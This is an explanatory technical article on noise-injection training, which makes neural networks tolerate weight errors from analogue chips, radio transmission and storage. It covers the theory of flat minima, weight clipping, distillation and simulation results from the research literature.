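# Training neural networks with injected weight noise: how it protects against perturbed weights, and what remains when retraining is impossible

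## What changes a network's weights after training

A neural network's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what the network does, can change after training. An analogue chip may store them imprecisely, or a radio channel may add noise to them on the way to a user. This unwanted change is called deployment noise. The standard defence is noise-injection training, which adds fresh artificial noise to the weights in each forward pass of training or retraining and then discards that noise, so that the network already works with slightly wrong weights before the real noise arrives.

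A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. Training uses examples with known answers. A loss function measures the gap between the network's outputs and those answers as a single number, and the gradient of the loss is how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Every training step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient. Training ends after many steps, when the loss stops falling much. On an ordinary digital computer, the weights then stay exactly the same.

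### Where deployment noise comes from

A digital processor has to fetch weights from memory, which can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. Analogue in-memory computing avoids this by multiplying inside the memory cells. Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues (2023), in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training*, describe the usual arrangement, a grid of cells called a crossbar. Each cell's conductance (how readily it passes current) encodes a weight. The inputs enter as voltages along the rows, and each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance. The currents in a column add up, so each column computes a sum of products in one step. Conductance cannot be negative, so each weight usually takes two cells, and the circuit subtracts one current from the other.

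A conductance is a physical property, and nobody can set it exactly. Programming noise is the error left after writing a weight to its cell. Read noise is the fluctuation when the circuit reads the cell, and drift is a slow change in the stored value. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2019) puts the combined error for existing devices at 1 to 10% of the intended conductance.

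Phase-change memory stores a value by making part of a cell crystalline and part amorphous. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, model its errors with formulas fitted to measured devices. The standard deviation of the programming noise rises from about 0.26 microsiemens for a target near zero to about 1.06 at the top of the range. The absolute error is therefore largest for large weights, although small weights have more error relative to their size. Conductance then drifts downward in proportion to (t/t₀)^(−ν), where t is the time since programming and t₀ is a reference time, which Rasch and colleagues set to 20 seconds. If ν is 0.05, a cell keeps about two thirds of its conductance after a day. A single correction factor on the outputs can undo the average loss, but not the variation that arises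 because ν differs from cell to cell. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, adds that analogue imperfections vary between devices because of manufacturing, and over time with conditions such as temperature.

Programming noise can noticeably lower the accuracy of current kinds of model. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) simulated the programming noise of a 64-core phase-change chip on Phi-3-mini, a language model with more than 3 billion weights, without specially preparing the model. Its average score over nine benchmarks fell from 70.0% to 62.0%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 79.9% to 58.5%.

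Sending weights by radio can also add noise to them. Jankowski, Gündüz and Mikolajczyk (2021), in *AirNet*, consider a car that must download a network optimised for the area it has just entered from the local base station. Sending VGG16, an older image classifier, means sending roughly 15 million 32-bit numbers. They estimate that this would take about 30 seconds over a standard LTE connection at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 5 dB, even with ideal error-correcting codes. They instead drop the codes and map each weight directly to one radio symbol, whose amplitude carries the value. This is much faster, but the channel adds noise to the received weights. *Analog RF Computing* (2026) goes further: a base station broadcasts waveforms that encode the weights, and the receiver multiplies them by its own inputs directly in analogue circuitry.

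Digital transmission also introduces errors. *Wireless AI Networks* (2026) reports a test on weights stored as short binary numbers. The researchers flipped one bit position in 1% of the weights, repeated this for every position, and found that the loss of accuracy depended on the position. Bit errors leave most weights intact and make a few badly wrong, whereas analogue noise makes every weight slightly wrong, so a defence tuned to one may not suit the other.

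Analogue storage keeps weights as continuous values in memory and reads them back for use elsewhere. It can store weights more densely than digital memory. *Neural Network Compression for Noisy Storage Devices* (Isik, Choi and colleagues, 2021) modelled phase-change cells that each reliably hold at most 2 bits, so a 32-bit weight needs 16 cells in digital form but could in principle fit into one in analogue form. Naive analogue storage reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on a ten-class task from 95.1% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. In these cells, both the average error and its spread depend on the value written. Jankowski and colleagues point out that a radio channel is different because its noise level changes with time and reception.

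Rounding weights to store them in fewer bits also shifts each weight to a nearby value, but unlike the other changes, it is deterministic, so the same weight always rounds the same way. *Denoising Noisy Neural Networks* (Shao, Liew and Gündüz, 2021) nevertheless counts rounding as a kind of weight noise, citing results that compression error behaves like Gaussian noise when the number of bits is high. That seems fair for fine rounding but doubtful for coarse rounding. Joshi and colleagues argue that networks trained to cope with rounding should not be expected to cope with random error, and the results of Büchel and colleagues mostly support this. A 4-bit version of Phi-3-mini, produced by the rounding method SpinQuant with fixed input ranges, averaged 63.3% without noise and 28.7% with the chip's noise, a much larger drop than the unrounded model's. Training with rounding did help, though,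 and a 4-bit model prepared that way lost only about 5 points.

### The basic model and its units

Most theory in this area starts from one equation, which Shao and colleagues write as

r = w + z

where w is the list of trained weights, z the noise and r the list of weights that the device actually uses. Each entry of z is an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and the same variance. This is a simplification. Phase-change noise depends on the stored value, drift pushes conductances in one direction, and bit errors are nothing like a bell curve. The model fits a plain radio channel best, and for chips it stands in for the combined effect of many small disturbances.

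The size of the noise means little without the size of the weights, so Shao and colleagues measure the weight-to-noise ratio (WNR) in decibels:

WNR = 10 log₁₀(variance of the weights / variance of the noise)

| WNR | Noise variance, relative to weight variance | Typical error, relative to typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | one hundredth | 0.1 |
| 10 dB | one tenth | 0.32 |
| 0 dB | equal | 1 |
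| −7 dB | five times as large | 2.2 |

The last column compares standard deviations. At −7 dB, a level Shao and colleagues tested, the typical error is more than twice the typical weight. Radio engineers usually quote the SNR instead, which is the power of the transmitted signal divided by the power of the channel noise. When a transmitter sends weights as amplitudes at fixed power, raising one ratio by 1 dB raises the other by 1 dB.

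With inputs (1, 0.5, 2) and weights (0.4, −0.6, 0.1), the correct weighted sum is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3. Adding noise of (0.05, −0.02, −0.08) changes the weights to (0.45, −0.62, 0.02) and the sum to 0.45 − 0.31 + 0.04 = 0.18. Most of the error comes from the third weight, because its noise is multiplied by the largest input. In general, the standard deviation of the sum's error equals the standard deviation of the noise times the length of the input vector, which is √(1² + 0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.3 here. If each weight's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the typical error is about 0.11, close to the 0.12 in this example.

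Chip researchers tend instead to measure error relative to the largest weight. A chip has a fixed range of conductances, and they usually map the largest weight to the top of that range. An error of, say, 3% of the range then becomes an error of 3% of the largest weight, for every weight that shares the scale. Joshi and colleagues set the scale per layer, while Büchel and colleagues set it per channel, the group of weights that feeds one output.

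Suppose the weights in a channel have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the largest is 0.5. Noise at 3% of the maximum has a standard deviation of 0.015. If one weight then grows to 2, the noise on all the others quadruples to 0.06, although they have not changed, and the ratio of their variance to that of the noise drops from 22.5 dB to 10.5 dB. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, identify this as a main way device errors do harm, because a few large weights set the scale and so enlarge the effect of every conductance error. Making all the weights larger can protect a network against noise of fixed size, but not against noise scaled to the maximum, which grows in proportion to the weights.

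Results are also hard to compare because noise is measured in different ways. If the largest weight is 2.5 standard deviations from zero, noise at 4% of that maximum corresponds to a WNR of 20 dB. In a radio experiment at −7 dB, the noise variance relative to the weights is about 500 times as large. Success on a chip at "4% noise" therefore doesn't show whether a network would work over a poor radio link.

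### Errors that stay and errors that are redrawn

Programming noise occurs once, when the chip's owner writes the weights. The error stays in the cells, so the network processes every later input with the same wrong weights. In the example above, the inputs (1, 0.5, 2) would give 0.18 every time. Büchel and colleagues call this static weight noise. The fast part of read noise adds a new error at each multiplication, so the same inputs might give 0.32 on the next reading and 0.27 on the one after that. Drift and the slow part of read noise change over hours or days but hardly at all during one forward pass, so Rasch and colleagues update them once for a chosen time after programming and hold them fixed while testing the network.

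Averaging repeated readings of one cell reduces redrawn noise but not programming error. Engineers can reduce programming error by writing the same weight to several cells and averaging them, but the typical error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cells. Isik and colleagues needed 512 cells per weight to bring their unprotected ResNet-18 back to 94.2% accuracy; with 64 cells it reached 27.1%. Because static noise differs between chips programmed with the same network, one chip may be more accurate than another for as long as both are in use.

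Noise can also affect a layer's activations, which are its inputs and outputs. Le Gallo and colleagues combine the main cases in one equation, simplified here: output = sum of (weight + weight noise) × (input + input noise), plus output noise. Converters between digital and analogue signals contribute to activation noise by rounding and clipping, and amplifiers contribute random fluctuations. The size of output noise doesn't depend on the input, but the effect of weight noise grows with the input. Doubling the inputs in the example doubles the error from −0.12 to −0.24.

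For redrawn noise, the distinction between weight errors and output errors is partly a matter of convention. Independent Gaussian errors in the weights add up to a Gaussian error in the output, so simulators often save time by adding a single error of the right size to the output. This shortcut does not work for static noise, because an image network applies the same weights, with the same errors, at many positions in an image.

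In simulations of 11 networks, Rasch and colleagues found that chip imperfections acting on inputs and outputs reduced accuracy more than any others, including weight noise. That ranking depends on the hardware they modelled, but it explains why chip researchers often use hardware-aware training, which simulates effects such as coarse signal conversion as well as weight noise.

### Clean training with noisy use, and noisy training with clean use

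Everything so far concerns a network trained on reliable digital hardware and then exposed to noise. Noise-injection training was designed for this case, which Shao and colleagues call noisy inference (inference is the use of a trained network).

In the opposite case, the physical system disturbs the weights during training, and the finished network runs on noise-free hardware. The standard example is over-the-air aggregation, in which a group of phones trains a shared model on their private data. To save time, the phones all send their weight updates at once as analogue radio signals, which add up in the air, and the base station receives the sum plus noise. The base station updates the model with this noisy sum and the next round of training starts from the result, so noise from every round enters the weights.

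Analogue chips can cause similar trouble when training happens on the chip itself. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) studies language models whose trainable weights are stored in devices with as few as 20 distinguishable conductance levels. An update smaller than one level is lost unless the system accumulates it with later updates. The same chip may also run the trained network, in which case both problems occur together.

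The term "noisy training" has two meanings. Klein uses it for deliberate noise injection, while Shao and colleagues use it for unavoidable noise during training. Injected noise disappears after each forward pass and its strength can be chosen freely, whereas unavoidable noise stays in the weights at a strength set by the channel or device.

In 2021, Shao and colleagues objected that noise-injection training requires retraining the network, and proposed estimating the clean weights from the noisy ones instead. Whoever holds the model often cannot retrain it. For example, a base station may store many networks that others trained, without the data to retrain them, let alone to prepare a version for each noise level. Noise injection also does not help when the noise occurs during training itself, a problem they considered open.

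## How training with injected noise works

Engineers usually start noise-injection training from a network that already works on a digital computer, and repeat these steps for each small batch of examples:

1. Draw a fresh random number for every weight.
2. Add these numbers to the stored weights and run the forward pass with the result.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient.
4. Use the gradient to update the stored, clean weights.
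5. Discard the noise.

Suppose a stored weight is 0.40 and its noise is 0.05, so the forward pass uses 0.45. If the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the update lowers the stored weight by 0.02, from 0.40 to 0.38. The noise affects this update only through the gradient.

The injected noise has to be drawn anew each time. If it stayed the same throughout, training would find weights that cancel one particular pattern of errors and are of little use on a chip with a different pattern. Rasch and colleagues use no measurements of individual chips when they retrain, so they can program the finished network onto many chips. Büchel and colleagues suspect that training with rounding protects less well because the model adapts too closely to errors that never vary.

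To imitate a chip's errors, Büchel and colleagues scale the injected noise to the largest weight in each channel:

W_noisy = W + γ · max|W| · τ

Here max|W| is the largest absolute weight in the channel, γ sets the strength of the noise, and τ is drawn separately for each weight from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1). If max|W| is 0.5 and γ is 0.03, a draw of τ = 0.8 turns a weight of 0.1 into 0.112. They found that a γ of 0.02 to 0.03 gave the best balance between robustness and accuracy. They also trained the noisy network to reproduce the outputs of the original clean one, a technique called distillation. *Noisy Machines* (Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues, 2020) had already combined distillation with noise injection.

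### Why noise favours flat minima

The loss at each step depends on the noise drawn, so over many steps training lowers the expected loss, which is the average over all possible noise. For a single weight w with noise z, the loss nearby is roughly

L(w + z) ≈ L(w) + L′(w)·z + ½·L″(w)·z²

where L′ is the slope of the loss and L″ its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The noise has mean zero, so the slope term averages out: errors in one direction raise the loss as much as errors in the other lower it. The last term does not average out, because z² is never negative. Its average is the noise variance σ², which leaves

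expected loss ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2)·L″(w)

With many weights, the curvature becomes a square table of numbers called the Hessian, H. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. The diagonal entries are the curvatures of the single weights, and the rest describe how pairs of weights interact. Since the noise on one weight is independent of the noise on any other, the products zᵢ·zⱼ average to zero and the interactions drop out. Only the sum of the diagonal, the trace, remains:

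expected loss ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2)·trace(H)

Training with noise therefore acts like ordinary training with an added penalty on curvature. It does not require computing the Hessian, which would have a trillion entries for a million weights. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022) derive the formula in full in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, and point out that the gradient from a single draw of noise is correct on average.

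The formula can be quite accurate. In *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) measured the average rise in loss over 100 random draws of weight noise for each of several fine-tuned networks. The trace predicted that rise to within 3%.

Two example minima show what the penalty does. One is sharp, with a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100. The other is flat, with a loss of 0.05 and a curvature of 10.

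| Noise σ | Expected loss, sharp minimum (50σ²) | Expected loss, flat minimum (0.05 + 5σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.052 |
| about 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Without noise, the sharp minimum has the lower loss. The two minima have equal loss where 50σ² = 0.05 + 5σ², at a σ of about 0.033, and at σ = 0.1 the flat minimum's loss is five times lower. The best weights therefore depend on the noise level. Training for σ = 0.1 leads to the flat minimum, where the loss without noise is 0.05 higher than at the sharp one. Training for σ = 0.02 leads to the sharp minimum, where noise of 0.1 raises the loss to 0.50.

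### The same function with different robustness

A flat minimum and a sharp one can compute the same function. An example is a network with one input, two layers and one weight in each layer, so that output = w₂·w₁·input. The input is 1, the correct output is 4, and the loss is half the squared error. The weights (4, 1) and (2, 2) both give exactly 4, and without noise the two networks give the same output for every input.

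With injected noise, the weights (4, 1) and (2, 2) have different expected losses. An error in w₁ reaches the output multiplied by w₂, and an error in w₂ reaches it multiplied by w₁, so the expected loss is about (σ²/2)·(w₁² + w₂²), where w₁² + w₂² is the trace of the Hessian. The trace is 17 for (4, 1) and 8 for (2, 2), so at σ = 0.1 the expected losses are 0.085 and 0.04.

Every pair of weights whose product is 4 is a perfect solution, and these pairs form a curve. Large networks also tend to have many connected solutions of this kind. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) describes how gradient descent with noise inside the loss drifts along the set of minima towards its flattest point. In the example, that point is very close to (2, 2).

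Discarding the noise after each step affects this drift. Each step removes the old noise from the noisy weights and adds new noise, so if one step adds a push of 0.05, the next step removes it. Such noise is called anticorrelated. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, found that anticorrelated noise moves training to wider minima, whereas independent noise that stays in the weights leaves training stuck in worse regions or even makes it diverge.

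The direction of the noise matters as well as its size. When some weights receive more noise than others, each weight's curvature counts in proportion to that weight's noise variance. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) gives a more general form of this result. According to *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026), the loss after training is nearly flat in most directions and curves strongly in only a few. A disturbance along one of those few can do far more damage than an equally large one elsewhere.

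Chip researchers often take a shortcut that departs from this theory. Zhou et al. and Büchel et al. use noisy weights in the forward pass but clean weights in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. In the two-weight network, the exact gradient for w₁ is the output error times the noisy w₂. The noise in w₂ also changes the output error, and the average product of this noise and the change it causes is exactly the part of the curvature penalty that acts on w₁. Using the clean w₂ removes that part. Zhou et al. describe the shortcut as an approximation. It works well in practice, but the curvature formula then only roughly describes the training.

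### Where the curvature formula fails

The formula ignores all terms beyond the second order, so it is accurate only when the noise is small. At σ = 1, it would give the sharp minimum in the table an expected loss of 50, while a classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of only about 2.3. Real loss surfaces bend away from the parabola long before that point. Orvieto and colleagues' proofs in the work on explicit regularization assume that the third derivatives are bounded and that the number of weights stays fixed while the noise shrinks.

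That second assumption is a problem for wide networks. In the two-weight network, the errors in w₁ and w₂ also multiply each other, which adds σ⁴/2 to the expected loss, or 0.00005 at σ = 0.1. But a hidden layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 such products, which together add 0.05, more than the curvature penalty for (2, 2). Orvieto and colleagues show that the variance from these products grows without limit as the layers get wider, and avoid it by adding noise to only one layer per training step. This gives the penalty they want, but deployment noise usually reaches all layers at once, so the products still add to the loss when the network is in use.

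Zhou and colleagues tested larger noise in LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits and reached 99.19% accuracy on clean weights. They made 100 noisy copies and split the squared error into how much the copies' outputs varied and how wrong their average output was. As the noise increased, both parts grew much larger than the original error. The variation became the larger part when the noise's standard deviation was about 0.6 times that of the weights, a WNR of 4.4 dB. The average output would stay correct in a purely linear network, but LeNet's nonlinear functions shift it, so even averaging many noisy copies would not fully restore the clean result.

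### Larger weights and clipping

Training can also lower the loss under noise of fixed size by making the weights larger, without finding a flatter minimum. Many image classifiers normalise the outputs of each layer to a standard size, so multiplying a layer's weights by ten doesn't change what later layers receive. The noise is then ten times smaller relative to the weights, and the WNR rises by 20 dB. Zhou and colleagues found that the weights soon grow in this way when their range isn't limited.

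Robustness that comes from enlarging the weights is usually no use in practice, because the weights have to shrink again to fit a chip's fixed range or a transmitter's limited power. Researchers therefore scale the injected noise to the weights. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) scales it to the largest weight in each filter (the equivalent of a channel), so that rescaling the weights cannot remove the noise.

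Making the noise proportional to each weight changes which solutions are robust. If the noise in the two-weight network is 5% of each weight, then (4, 1) has noise of 0.2 and 0.05, while (2, 2) has noise of 0.1 on both weights. Each error is multiplied by the other weight, so each contributes 0.2 to the output, and (2, 2) is no longer more robust than (4, 1).

Spreading a calculation over more weights still reduces the error from noise. Suppose a single input of 1 and a weight of 0.4 produce an output of 0.4. With noise at 3% of the largest weight, the output's error is typically 0.012. If four inputs of 1 carry the same information, four weights of 0.1 can produce the same output. Each weight then has noise of 0.003, and the output's typical error is 0.006 because independent errors partly cancel.

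With scaled noise, a few unusually large weights, or outliers, still increase the noise on their whole channel. Weight clipping limits this by setting any weight beyond a chosen limit to that limit. Büchel and colleagues clip after every update, with each channel's limit set at a chosen multiple of its weights' standard deviation. In the earlier example, one weight grew to 2 and quadrupled the noise on the others. A limit of 2.5 standard deviations would bring that weight back to about 0.5 and prevent the increase.

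To stop the weights from growing, Zhou and colleagues considered either recalculating the noise level after every update or clipping the weights to a fixed range and keeping the noise level fixed. Clipping gave more stable training and better results.

For language models, clipping may matter even more than noise injection. When Büchel and colleagues tested the two separately, clipping gave more robustness, although combining them worked best. They explain clipping's advantage by the physics of phase-change cells, where the error is smaller relative to the stored value at higher conductances. Removing outliers lets the ordinary weights use those higher conductances. If that is right, much of these models' robustness comes from using the chip's range better rather than from flat minima.

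### Early work and the link to generalisation

The idea dates from an earlier generation of analogue chips. In 1992 Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, argued against the common belief that inaccuracy during training is harmful. The full journal version followed in 1994. They added noise of up to 40% of each weight's value and reduced it to 1% as training converged. Their analysis used a second-order expansion like the one above, which produced a penalty on the squared sensitivity of the outputs to each weight and another term that depends on the remaining errors and can be negative. They expected the penalty to spread a network's dependence evenly over its weights and so make it more tolerant of faults.

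To test this, Murray and Edwards trained 35 networks at each noise level and then deleted weights at random. Networks trained with more noise lost accuracy more slowly. In a task of deciding whether a small image showed an eye, accuracy on new faces also rose, from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% with 40% noise. They conceded that their expansion was not quantitatively valid at such high noise levels, so the experiments support the general idea better than the formula.

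An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, compared noise on inputs, outputs, weights and weight updates. An showed analytically that weight noise makes the output a smoother function of the weights. In simulations, weight noise improved generalisation (performance on new data) in a classification task but not in a regression task, where the network predicts a number. Input noise helped in both. Jim, Giles and Horne, in *An analysis of noise in recurrent neural networks*, extended the approach to recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each step, and concluded that controlled noise may improve convergence and generalisation.

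More recent results for clean weights are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on three tasks and found that ordinary weight noise improved test accuracy by only about half a point, within the normal variation between runs. They blame the slope term, which averages to zero over many draws but can outweigh the much weaker curvature signal in any single step. To fix this, they compute the gradient twice, once with the noise added and once with the same noise subtracted, so that the slope terms cancel exactly. This doubles the computation per step. On a set of retina images, the method raised accuracy to 66.6%, compared with 62.3% for ordinary weight noise and 61.7% for no noise. Because these tests used clean weights, they do not directly show that the network is more robust to deployment noise, although the lower curvature suggests it is.

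There is some theory to explain why flat minima might do better on new data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most roughly

√(C · α · r² / n)

where C is the largest possible loss, α an upper limit on the trace of the Hessian, r a limit on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and n the number of training examples. Halving the trace lowers this limit by about 30%, and having four times as much data halves it. The proof treats the trained network as the centre of a cloud of noisy networks. If the whole cloud performs well on the training data, the result is less likely to depend on accidental details of those examples.

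For networks that will actually run with noise, Jacobson and colleagues derive a different bound:

noisy test loss at σ_test ≤ noisy training loss at σ_train + h(‖w‖²/σ_train²)

where σ_train is larger than σ_test, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and h is a function that rises with its argument. More training noise increases the training loss but lowers h. The smallest bound can therefore lie at a training noise above the noise expected in use. This doesn't prove that extra noise always helps, since a lower upper limit on the loss need not mean a lower loss.

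Their experiments give this some support. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and tested it at σ = 0.07. Accuracy was 47.1% after training without noise, 59.4% after training at 0.07 and 61.4% after training at 0.08. On another image set, the network trained with the strongest noise had the highest training loss under noise but the best test accuracy at every noise level, so the benefit came from better generalisation, not a closer fit to the training data. The gains over matched noise are modest. At σ = 0.07 the result varied by nearly 3 points between draws of noise, and at σ = 0.02 there was almost no gain. Training at 0.08 also lowered accuracy on clean weights from 79.3% to 77.1%, the same trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy as between the two minima in the table.

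Very strong noise can also make training harder. Jacobson and colleagues found that early in training it pushes the weights into regions so flat that the gradients are tiny, and training stalls before the loss is low. Starting without noise and raising it gradually increased the accuracy at σ = 0.07 from 61.4% to 65.3%. Murray and Edwards had instead lowered the noise towards the end of training. Zhang and colleagues, who used much weaker noise for fine-tuning, saw no significant benefit from changing it over time. Probably no single schedule suits every noise level.

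Sharpness-aware minimisation, an alternative to training with random noise, moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. In Jacobson and colleagues' tests, it beat random noise at σ = 0.02, with 79.1% against 77.7%, but fell well behind at σ = 0.07, with 53.6% against 61.4%. They attribute the shortfall to the same vanishing-gradient problem, which was much worse for this method.

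### Depth, width and the limits of theory

Errors pass from layer to layer, so a deep network gives them more opportunity to grow. *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) contains a simple bound for networks in which every layer connects all its inputs to all its outputs. If the error in each layer's weights is at most a fraction ε of their size, the output error is at most

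[(1 + ε)^L − 1] × (product of the sizes of all layers) × (size of the input)

where L is the number of layers. For ε = 0.02, the bracket is 0.22 for 10 layers, 1.7 for 50 and 6.2 for 100. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) finds similar exponential growth in deep networks without nonlinear functions, and Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound how far an error in one layer can grow in the layers after it.

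These bounds assume that every error is in the worst possible direction, which is rarely true of random errors. If each of 50 layers adds an independent error of 2% and no layer amplifies errors more than it amplifies the signal, the typical total error is about 0.02 × √50, or 14%, compared with 170% under the bound. Random error still grows with depth, but much more slowly than the exponential formula suggests.

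Zhou and colleagues tested this on two variants of LeNet, one with two extra layers and one with wider layers. The deeper version lost more accuracy under noise than the original, and the wider one lost less. They also estimated how much information about the input remained in the output, and found that it decayed faster in deeper and narrower networks. They attribute this to every layer adding more noise, and to wide layers offering several redundant paths for the same information. *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications* (2021) proves a similar result for networks whose units output one of two values and sometimes give the wrong one.

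Whether width helps depends on the noise model. In the analysis by Orvieto and colleagues, the noise on each weight stays the same size as the layer grows, so adding units eventually adds more noise than the network can tolerate. Zhou and colleagues kept the ratio of noise to weights fixed in each layer, so their networks could benefit from redundancy. They also cite a 1990 analysis of networks with simple linear threshold units, in which the error rate rose with the number of layers but hardly depended on their width. The *AirNet* experiments showed that even within a single network, some layers are more sensitive to noise than others.

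Theory cannot predict the accuracy of a given large network under noise. The curvature formula estimates the rise in average loss, but accuracy falls only when noise changes which answer the network ranks first. If the loss rises by 0.1, the network could be slightly less confident on every image but make no new mistakes, or it could make a few confident errors. The bounds on generalisation and depth are upper limits, often far above the values seen in practice. The analyses also leave out much of what a real chip does to its inputs and outputs. Büchel and colleagues had to run each benchmark with ten different draws of a chip's programming noise to learn how Phi-3-mini would score under it.

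## Simulations in which training noise matches deployment noise

Researchers usually use software simulations to measure a network's accuracy under weight noise. They train one network normally and another with injected noise, add random errors to the weights of both, and compare their accuracy. Conditions are best for the defence when the noise is matched, meaning that the added errors have the same distribution and strength as the noise injected during training.

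A simulation can compare two networks that differ only in the injected noise, so any difference in accuracy must come from that noise. It also makes it easy to repeat the test with new random errors. *Device Variation Effects on Neural Network Inference Accuracy* (Wang, Park and Lu, 2022) simulated writing a network onto a chip 40 times for each condition. The network, a Wide ResNet, scored 95.1% without noise on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Without noise injection during training, the loss of accuracy became unacceptable once the programming error exceeded about 4% of the memory cells' range. Fine-tuning with injected noise raised the average accuracy and reduced the differences between the 40 copies, but it didn't fully make up for large errors. On the harder CIFAR-100, an error of 2% was enough to reduce accuracy significantly.

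In a simulation, the researcher chooses both the training noise and the test noise, so they match by construction. The results therefore can't show whether the simulated noise resembles a real chip's. A network could pass such a test and still fail on a chip whose errors are, for instance, correlated between neighbouring cells.

### Image classifiers with Gaussian weight noise

Jacobson and colleagues made one of the cleanest comparisons, training every ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and changing only the injected noise. Each result below is an average over three trained networks, with ten draws of noise for each. Noise levels are relative to the largest weight in each filter. The undefended network scored 79.3% without noise.

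| Noise σ | Undefended, with noise | Trained with matched noise, with noise | Trained with matched noise, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.2% | 77.6% | 78.9% |
| 0.03 | 72.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 70.4% | 78.7% |
| 0.07 | 47.1% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

At σ = 0.02 there is little loss to recover, and the gain from the defence is about as large as the variation between draws. At 0.05 the defence recovers 14 of the 23 points lost, and at 0.07 it recovers 12 of 32. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the researchers kept each network's weights from the epoch at which it did best on the test images with weight noise.

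In 2020, Zhou and colleagues tested the defence on a larger task, using ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They clipped the weights at two standard deviations either side of zero and measured the noise against that whole range. Noise equal to 6% of the range is therefore 12% of the largest weight, a WNR of about 12 dB. They retrained for 30 epochs and tested each retrained model with 50 draws of the noise. The network scored 74.9% without noise.

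| Noise, as a share of the weight range | No retraining | Noise injection | Noise injection and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.0% | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| 4% | 64.4% | 70.1% | 71.4% |
| 6% | 46.3% | 65.3% | 67.5% |

At the highest noise level, noise injection alone recovers about two thirds of the loss. The comparison is less strict than Jacobson and colleagues', because the undefended network didn't get the extra 30 epochs. But that network was already fully trained, so the extra epochs probably account for little of the 19-point gain.

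Their results on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. ResNet-32, retrained for 150 epochs, had a clean accuracy of 93.8%. With noise of about 10% of the range, it scored 90.5% without retraining, 91.9% with noise injection, and 92.8% with both noise injection and distillation. But they describe the unretrained network as performing "very poorly" under noise, which doesn't fit a loss of three points. The effect is clearer in a ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights and activations, which scored 92.9% without noise. At a noise level of 7.3%, it scored 80.9% without retraining and 90.3% with noise injection.

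### Why a clean teacher helps

Zhou and colleagues regarded the information that a network loses to noise as a loss of capacity, and they added distillation to make up for it. In distillation, the noisy network (the student) learns from the probabilities that a clean copy of the network (the teacher) assigns to every class. These probabilities provide more information about each example than an ordinary label, which gives only the correct class.

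The method first softens these probabilities. A classifier gives each class a score z and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. With scores of 6, 3 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 95%, 5% and 0.2%. A temperature of 6, which Zhou and colleagues used, gives 51%, 31% and 19%, so the student also learns which wrong answers are nearly right. The student's loss combines its error against the true label with its error against the teacher's softened probabilities.

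On CIFAR-10, distillation let ResNet-32 tolerate about 40% more noise than noise injection alone, which is nearly twice the noise variance. In the 4-bit ResNet-18, it kept accuracy within one point of the clean baseline up to a noise level of about 7%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a high temperature steadies training by making the softened outputs less sensitive to weight errors. This may help the student find better weights, but the temperature alone can't make the finished network more robust, because dividing all the scores by a temperature of 6 doesn't change which class ranks first.

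Later results disagree on how much distillation adds. Rasch and colleagues found that it helped when training was short, but that with longer training the advantage disappeared for most of their networks, though not for a speech recogniser. In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still found a clear benefit after 100 epochs for ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-100.

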